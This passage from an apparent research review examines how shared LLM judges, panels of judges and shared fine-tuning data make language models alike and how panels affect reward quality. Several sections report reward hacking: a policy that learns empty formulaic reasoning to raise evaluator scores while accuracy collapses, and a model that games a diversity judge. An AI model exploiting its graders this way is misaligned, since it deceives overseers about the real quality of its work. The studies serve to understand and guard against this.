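These calculations assume that both policies reach the optimum. With no KL penalty, as in Olmo 3, the starting differences would disappear at the optimum, because both policies would give only the judge's highest-scoring answers, provided they could find them. Developers stop training well before the optimum, so only experiments can show the size of the effect.

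### How alike the models are

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had each model write 50 answers to every request. They studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. To compare answers, they computed the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction.

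The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data or contamination by synthetic text as possible causes, but could not determine the cause because the developers keep many training details private.

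Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from six reward models and four language-model judges. The models agreed with people substantially less among answers that people had rated similarly, and among answers on which people disagreed. A judge's taste is most likely to decide the reward in those cases.

Some of that drop was unavoidable. When answers have almost the same average rating, most of the remaining variation is noise, so even an excellent judge will correlate poorly with it. The researchers did not test whether the judges' preferences in these cases made policies more alike. A judge that chose at random between equally good answers would correlate just as poorly with people, but it would not pull models toward any particular answer.

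The similarity figures need a baseline too. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 of the models. The original baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, with a median of about 0.11. A similarity of 0.8 looks extraordinary against that baseline partly because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and often a format, even when their ideas differ.

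Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Some excess similarity remains, because 61.2% of pairs in one of the original experiments scored above 0.8, two to three times the share here.

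However, that 61.2% came from pairs of answers by the same model, so the remaining excess is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models resemble each other. The original averages for different models start at 0.71, about the same as the new baseline, and exceed that baseline by roughly 0.1 at most. This comparison is only approximate because the two analyses used somewhat different sets of models and prompts.

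The new baseline may also subtract too much. It comes from language models' answers, so a style that all the models share would raise the similarity even between answers with different ideas. If common judges had produced that style, subtracting the baseline would hide their effect. Human answers to the same prompts would help separate shared style from the similarity that comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any finding of excess agreement depends on the baseline and on which models and questions a study includes.

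### A census of one-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees and hammer for 95% of the tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

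Word frequency does not explain which answers were most common. In just 14 categories, the most common answer was also the one that appears most often in ordinary text. The one-word limit did not create the agreement either. When Parikh let the models reply freely, oak still led with 95%.

People's answers vary more than the models' do. Parikh compared the models' answers with first responses from an older study in which people listed members of a category. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. For trees, 31% of people said oak first.

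Pooling eight answers per model mixes each model's repetition of its own answers with agreement between models, so Parikh also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with complete data, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. The models' votes were as spread out as 2.2 equally popular answers per category would be, compared with 8.9 for people's. This is clear evidence of similarity between models, whatever the cause. The human participants were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

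The census measures which answer a model chooses, not how it writes. A model's choice of oak can be explained without a shared judge. However, the differences between models suggest that post-training matters. Heavily post-trained assistants from the major developers gave the most typical answers, while lightly trained models and models trained to adopt personas gave the least typical ones. The models in these groups also differ in size and age.

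DeepSeek provides a closer comparison, because its V3-0324 and V3.2 models share a base model. Parikh scored each model by surprisal, the average −log₂ probability of its answers among those of all the other models. Each additional bit means the answers were half as likely. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, which made V3.2 one of the most unusual models in the census. Later training evidently made V3.2's answers less typical. Some of the gap came from wider sampling, since it shrank to 0.55 bits when Parikh had the models give their most probable answers.

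Settings at the time of use also affect how typical a model's answers are. Of 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning first, 22 gave more typical answers when they reasoned first. Researchers who survey finished assistants could therefore mistake an effect of default settings for an effect of training.

### Similarity before the rewards

If shared judges were the main reason models converge, the convergence should appear or grow sharply when developers begin training on judges' preferences. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed the Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. At each stage, the models wrote 50 answers to each of the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and reinforcement learning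 raised it only modestly, and the requests with the most uniform answers remained largely the same.

This experiment measured each model's similarity to itself, so it can't show directly when different models became alike. Parikh partly addressed this by measuring the surprisal of three open models' answers at each stage against the 105 models in the census. Lower surprisal means that a model's answers were more typical of the other models.

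| Stage | Olmo 3.1 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 5.82 | 8.69 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 3.74 | 5.62 |
| After DPO | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 3.26 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning made by far the largest difference, partly because it teaches the model to answer questions at all, whereas a base model only continues text. The later steps don't have this problem, and the changes they made were small. After DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had labeled, Tulu 3 gave slightly less typical answers than before. "Serendipity" followed the same pattern in the larger Olmo model. It appeared in none of the base model's 199 attempts and in 14% of the fine-tuned model's answers, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

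These results are evidence against shared judges as the main source of agreement on one-word answers. They are much weaker evidence about prose, because the judges in these recipes scored explanations, advice and other full replies, where they could reward tone, layout and caveats. Fortier and colleagues noticed more formatting, such as bold type, in answers after reinforcement learning, though the ideas had changed little.

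Much of the agreement may come from pretraining. Parikh took the six or so most common answers in each category and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In the larger Olmo model, fine-tuning left this figure at 68% but increased the most common answer's share of the probability.

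Fortier and colleagues tested the same idea by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The fine-tuned model still settled on a preferred comparison for four of the five. They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When that metaphor used the model's preferred comparison, the comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. The model did not learn implausible comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, though it could learn the one for time from five to seven copies.

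They also found strong preferences in base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Beginning the text with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot might, was enough to produce them. Llama 3.1 then used a river in 87% of its metaphors for time, while Olmo 3 used a thief in 85% and Qwen3 used a thief in 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different most common metaphor for nostalgia (a time machine, a blanket or a ghost).

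Each base model already leans toward a few answers, but different base models don't always lean toward the same ones. Finished chat models agree more on metaphors for time than these base models do. In the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, the river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' metaphors and in 80.5% of those from 15 newer models. This contrast is only suggestive, because the prompt affects which comparison a base model produces. If later training moved models from comparing time to a thief to comparing it to a river, the cause could have been a judge that scored river metaphors higher or shared fine-tuning text.

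### Shared text as a rival cause

Developers share much more than judges. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data, such as the Common Crawl archive, along with similar architectures, similar training objectives and overlapping fine-tuning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links the similarity of models' errors to shared developers, architectures and model size. A review in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) names post-training most often as the main cause of lost variety. This need not conflict with the evidence from the open models, because post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as training on rewards.

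Models may also converge because the companies behind the judges supply much of the fine-tuning text. For Olmo 3's chat model, the developers replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1, which also judged some of the model's preference pairs. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generated its simulated examples of tool use. If several developers fine-tune on GPT-4.1's answers, their models can come to resemble GPT-4.1, and one another, before any judge scores their outputs.

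This reply supports the claim that a few models influence many others, but through copied text instead of rewards. Replacing the judge would not remove that text, so a developer who wanted to avoid this kind of convergence would also need to change the sources of the fine-tuning data.

Evidence from base models can also reflect the influence of other models, because recent web data used for pretraining contains text by chatbots, and some developers add synthetic examples on purpose. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 settled on favorite metaphors with less prompting because it had seen more text in the style of instructions and answers during pretraining. They did not examine any model's pretraining data, so they could not separate common human habits from habits learned from earlier models. For example, a model could have learned the old human metaphor of time as a river from either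 source.

### An experiment on sharing

No published study seems to isolate shared judges as a cause of similarity between models. The closest is *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which compares hiring decisions across ten model families. Post-training made the models agree more, including on which applicants to reject, so more applicants were rejected by every model. The study does not identify which part of post-training was responsible. It also measures decisions rather than style, and models could agree about an applicant while explaining the decision in very different prose.

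A direct test could extend the design described earlier, in which copies of one policy train under different judges, by adding a second starting model. With two judges, that gives four policies, 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B, where the number is the starting model and the letter is the judge. If S is the similarity between two policies' answers, the effect of sharing is

$$\frac{S(1A,2A)+S(1B,2B)}{2}-\frac{S(1A,2B)+S(1B,2A)}{2}$$

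Suppose two pairs of policies that share a judge have similarities of 0.78 and 0.76, and two pairs with different judges have similarities of 0.74 and 0.73. The effect of sharing a judge is the difference between the averages, 0.77 − 0.735 = 0.035. Each policy appears once in each average, so a policy that has only become more repetitive should affect both averages similarly. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

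Any preference the two judges share would also cancel, however large its effect on the models. Researchers could estimate that effect separately by comparing the four policies with the models they started from.

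## Whether a variety of judges helps

If training with one judge pulls a policy toward the style that judge scores highly, an obvious remedy is to use several judges. A developer can have them all score every answer and combine the scores into one reward. Drawing one judge at random for each prompt takes less compute. A developer using a single judge can choose one from a different model family than the policy, which avoids the bias judges can have toward answers from their own family. These methods all change a single training run. Across the industry, variety can also come from developers using different judges, even if each uses only one.

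A panel of judges may judge better than any of its members, but it adds no variety across the industry if every developer adopts the same panel. The average of five judges' scores is still one reward, and it multiplies every policy's probabilities by the same factor, just as a single shared judge's score would.

### What averaging does to the judges' tastes

In the simplified model of a judge that likes familiar text, judge j's reward for an answer is q + α log π_j, where π_j is the answer's probability under that judge. Averaging the rewards of n judges leaves q unchanged and averages the logarithms. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the optimal policy is

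$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n}\pi_j^{1/n}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}\cdot\exp(q/\beta)$$

The panel therefore acts like one judge whose probabilities are the geometric mean of its members' probabilities. Averaging this way weakens a preference that only one judge has, but not one that all the judges share. If all four judges on a panel give one answer three times the probability of another, so does the panel. If only one of them does and the other three give both answers equal probability, the panel's ratio is the fourth root of three, or about 1.3.

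Suppose two judges assign three equally good answers probabilities of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The geometric means, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27. The third answer rises from 0.20 to 0.27, although neither judge ranks it first, because each of the other two answers gets only 0.1 from one of the judges.

The table shows what this means for two developers whose reference policies give the three answers equally often, with α/β at 2.

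| Judges | First developer's model | Second developer's model | Chance that their answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the first judge | 91%, 2%, 7% | 91%, 2%, 7% | 83% |
| Both use the panel | 39%, 39%, 22% | 39%, 39%, 22% | 35% |
| Each uses a different judge | 91%, 2%, 7% | 2%, 91%, 7% | 4% |

Models trained with a shared panel of judges repeat themselves less, and match each other less often, than models trained with one shared judge. Models match far less often still when each developer uses a different judge, but each model then repeats itself most of the time. A developer who wants its own model's output to vary could therefore reasonably prefer the shared panel, while a regulator who wants models to differ from each other could prefer separate judges.

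Strong optimization can also make a policy give the panel's compromise answer most of the time. If two judges assign three answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the third answer has the highest geometric mean. With α/β at 8, a policy trained under the panel gives that answer 72% of the time. Under either judge alone, the policy would give that judge's favorite more than 99% of the time.

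Mixing policies trained under separate judges has a different effect. In the first example, a developer could train one policy under each judge and pick one at random to answer each user. Users would then see the three answers 46%, 46% and 7% of the time, so both judges' favorites remain common and the compromise stays rare. The difference is greatest for an answer that one judge scores highly and the other scores very low. If its probabilities under the two policies are 0.5 and 0.001, their ordinary average is 0.25, but their geometric mean is only 0.02. In practice, a judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 can't lower an answer's reward without limit, so it can't suppress the answer as strongly as this.

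The same distinction applies to distillation. The optimum for on-policy distillation from two judges at once, with their rewards averaged, is the geometric mean of their distributions, while the optimum for fine-tuning on equal amounts of text from both is the ordinary average.

Training with a randomly drawn judge gives nearly the same result as training with a panel. If the developer draws a new judge every time a prompt comes up, the average reward over many draws equals the panel's average, so both methods have the same optimum. The reward is noisier with random draws, but each answer needs only one judge.

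GRPO changes this, because it rescales the scores in each group. Suppose one judge gives two answers 4 and 6, and another gives them 7.1 and 7.0. The panel's averages are 5.55 and 6.5, so the panel ranks the answers as the judge with the wider range of marks does. If a judge is drawn at random for each update instead, each judge decides half of the updates on average, and the rescaling gives both equal weight.

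*AgentTune* (2026), which describes a toolkit for training AI agents that use tools, includes a milder form of random drawing. It picks the judge's prompt at random on each call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed wording. The judge model stays the same, so any of its preferences that don't depend on the prompt remain.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging also reduces noise. If n judges make errors of equal variance and the errors are independent, the variance of their average is n times smaller. If each pair of judges' errors has a correlation of ρ, the reduction is smaller, and the panel carries as much information as

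$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. This is the effective number of judges. It can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges chose between answers in 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges (10/(1 + 9 × 0.206)). At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 4.9 independent judges.

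The researchers then compared panels on 400 of the same kind of pairs, adding current models from the major developers.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
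| Those six and the five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three companies count as only 1.4 independent judges by this measure. Adding open-weight models makes the panel more independent, because their errors correlate at just 0.07 with those of the leading models. But the effective number describes how much averaging helps, not how good the panel is, and the three leading models still gave the most accurate majority vote. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

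Some of the 0.56 may come from wrong labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that independent noise in the standard of quality looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If judges whose real mistakes are independent disagree with the labels on 8% of pairs, and half of that 8% is due to wrong labels, their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.43. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of the labels, the correlation for their ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. The effect was small because those judges make many more mistakes of their own than judges that agree with the labels on 92% of pairs.

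The effective number can also rise when a panel gets worse. In another test, the researchers reversed labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favored the response the original label had rejected. The majority's choices became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A small group of judges that fail together can make a panel much less reliable while barely raising the average correlation.

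All these figures concern verdicts about which answer is better. The effective number of judges could be quite different for taste in prose. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, much of what was familiar to one trained model was also familiar to the other. If judges' bonuses for familiar text had a correlation of 0.7, for example, a panel of five would be worth only 1.3 independent judges on those bonuses.

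### Judges from other families

A judge from a different model family than the policy has no family bias toward the policy's answers, and it seems less likely to pass on hidden preferences like those that Kim and Choi planted. But it can draw the policy toward another family's habits, whereas a model that judges itself mostly reinforces its own.

Outside judges may also have much in common with the policy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that make the same mistakes as they do. Similarity needs a correction for accuracy, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. The researchers used

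$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.64 for shared correct answers plus 0.013 for coinciding mistakes. If they actually agree 79% of the time, κ is about 0.39. The researchers' version uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their final choices.

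Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without seeing a reference answer, whether 39 models had correctly answered free-text questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% of those by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, not only to those in their own family, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. The researchers conclude that excluding the judge's own model from a comparison isn't enough to make it fair. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

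*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend in larger samples. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Accurate models chose the same wrong option more often than others did, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer marked as wrong.

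That study also used one model's answers as the standard for marking other models. This judge gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any mistake they shared with it. It undervalued more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

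A judge that shares a model's misconception will accept the mistake however the model words it, so both studies provide little evidence about style. But they weaken the assumption that a judge from another company is independent.

Even adding a different kind of judge may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities over permitted answers and writes no text. The judges applied rubrics to essays, dialogues and other material that people had already rated. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the human raters may have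 followed conventions missing from the rubrics. In that case, the judges were interpreting incomplete rubrics in the same sensible way, but a policy trained on their verdicts would still learn that shared interpretation.

### What a panel can protect against

Afrin and Shihab work out when a panel makes exploitation harder. They split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. For n judges whose own parts are independent and equally variable,

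$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n},\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement among judges doesn't reflect the errors they share, so agreement is no evidence that they are right. Suppose a panel of four judges has a shared error with variance Var(c) = 1 and individual errors with variance Var(u) = 4. Its disagreement is 3, and its average error has a variance of 2. A second panel of four, with Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.4, has a disagreement of only 0.3, but its average error has a variance of 4.1, about twice that of the first panel.

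Analyzing the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share. If every judge overrates bulleted lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the panel, such as human ratings or a program that checks the answer.

The theory also covers a policy that offers K answers, from which the panel picks the one it scores highest. If v measures the variability of the panel's average error, the panel overrates its choice by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant leniency. For a single judge with v = 1 and 32 answers, the limit is 2.6. A panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges lowers it to 1.4. But the panel's limit rises with K and reaches 2.6 at about 185,000 answers, so a panel delays exploitation but does not rule it out. These are upper limits,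 and they apply to training only if the spread of the judges' errors stays the same as the policy changes, which may not hold if the policy learns to exploit those errors.

In a small experiment, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. On average, the full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the judges was clearly better than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the judges had few correct answers to find.

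### Panels used as rewards

Results from training are mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on medical and scientific rubrics, using five judges separately and then in pairs. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257, and the models trained with a single judge scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Training on the average of the marks from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307, between the scores for the two judges alone (0.296 and 0.338).

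The pair did better when the researchers ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. They gave each such answer the average reward of the rest of its group, so it had no effect on the update. Removing about 5% of answers this way raised the score to 0.347. A pairing of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini that also gave more weight to the more confident judge reached 0.364, the best result. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but the same method still came first when another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regraded the answers.

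These gains may be fragile. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, averaging alone scored 0.314. Removing the 2% of answers with the most disagreement lowered the score to 0.273, removing 5% raised it to 0.330, and removing 9% lowered it to 0.301. This uneven pattern suggests that scores vary considerably between training runs. The researchers also chose the 5% setting using HealthBench prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with five runs per method, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

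Dropping answers on which the two judges disagree should reduce the influence of preferences that only one judge has, because those preferences cause the disagreements. It does not reduce the influence of preferences they share. Liu, Harrington and colleagues note that it can also discard a correct warning when one judge flags a safety problem that the other misses.

A panel also failed to stop exploitation in Rentschler and Roberts's *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). They trained a Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics by asking an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and using the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this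 is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Averaging logarithms should make a panel hard to exploit, because one low probability pulls the result down sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the geometric mean is 0.29. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had again found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

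Showing the evaluator true answers for a small share of prompts worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to self-evaluation and gave the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the prompts, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This fits the theory, because a true answer can expose an error that all the evaluators share.

Yue and Vance tested a panel of five judges from different developers that shared a doubt about a whole category of answers, the capitals of former states. The reward depended on a majority vote, which at the strict threshold rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers in that category. After training, the Qwen student refused to answer questions about 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama student refused 95%. Training with single judges at the same strictness had produced refusal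 rates of 53% to 82% for Qwen and 89% to 98% for Llama, so using a panel did not reduce refusals.

The judges' rejections overlapped heavily. Of the correct answers that any one judge rejected on the dataset used for this test, 76% to 88% were also rejected by at least two of three other judges. Part of the effect was still specific to each judge, and a panel could dilute that part. Where one judge rejected a capital that another accepted, the first judge's students were 11 to 17 percentage points more likely to refuse it. But most of the loss came from what the judges shared. Students that learned without a judge, from the majority vote of their own samples from before training, refused only 9% and 11% of the capitals.

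Voting can strengthen a preference that judges share. If five judges each prefer answers with a closing summary 60% of the time, and their remaining variation is independent, a majority will prefer such answers 68% of the time. The vote reduces the random variation that was hiding part of the preference. Lower noise, usually the main argument for a panel, therefore makes the reward more consistent about shared tastes as well as about quality.

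### Correcting judges toward a consensus

A developer can adjust each judge to agree more with the others instead of averaging their verdicts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *UDA* for judges that rank models with Elo ratings, the chess system in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. For each comparison, a small neural network adjusts the verdict and sets how much the comparison counts, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. They trained the network without human labels to bring every judge's ratings close to the average of all the judges' original ratings.

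The method reduced extreme self-preference. Before correction, judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. After correction, the range was 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The smaller spread shows only that the training worked, since the network had learned to reduce it. The correlation with people is better evidence of accuracy. But the comparison is between corrected judges and judges acting alone, and a plain average of the original ratings might have produced much of the same gain. A particularly accurate judge may even get worse, because the correction moves it toward less accurate ones.

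A consensus also keeps whatever bias most of the judges share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a majority favors long answers, their method could reinforce that preference by correcting the judges that don't. And if each developer adjusted its own judge toward a common consensus, the judges would become more alike, even though the developers still used different models. The researchers tested the method on ranking finished models, so its effect as a training reward is unknown.

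### Style and diversity after training

Length is the only feature of form that has been compared across judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained policies under single judges, starting from an average of 1,610 characters per answer. The average rose to 3,016 characters with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini, 4,260 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. Averaging these judges' scores might moderate the differences, but we would still expect longer answers, because training under each judge made them much longer.

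The closest test of diversity used one judge, rather than a panel, to supply the reward. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to solve mathematics problems in more varied ways by having a Qwen judge reward different approaches. A GPT model that took no part in training also measured the variety. For models that had not trained against the Qwen judge, GPT's measurements showed more variety than Qwen's. After training with the diversity reward, Qwen's showed more than GPT's in every version of the experiment. The trained model had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge rated as different, while GPT's measurements showed the underlying strategies becoming more alike. A panel's own scores would be an equally poor guide to whether training with that panel had preserved diversity.

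No published experiment seems to have trained policies under a panel of judges and then measured their style or their similarity to one another. The proposed test with two starting models and two judges could do this by also training each starting model under a panel of judges A and B, producing policies 1P and 2P. If the panel mainly dilutes each judge's taste, 1P and 2P should resemble each other less than 1A and 2A do, but more than 1A and 2B do. If judges A and B have nearly the same taste, all three pairs should be about equally similar. The test would also need human ratings to check that any extra variety had not come from worse answers.
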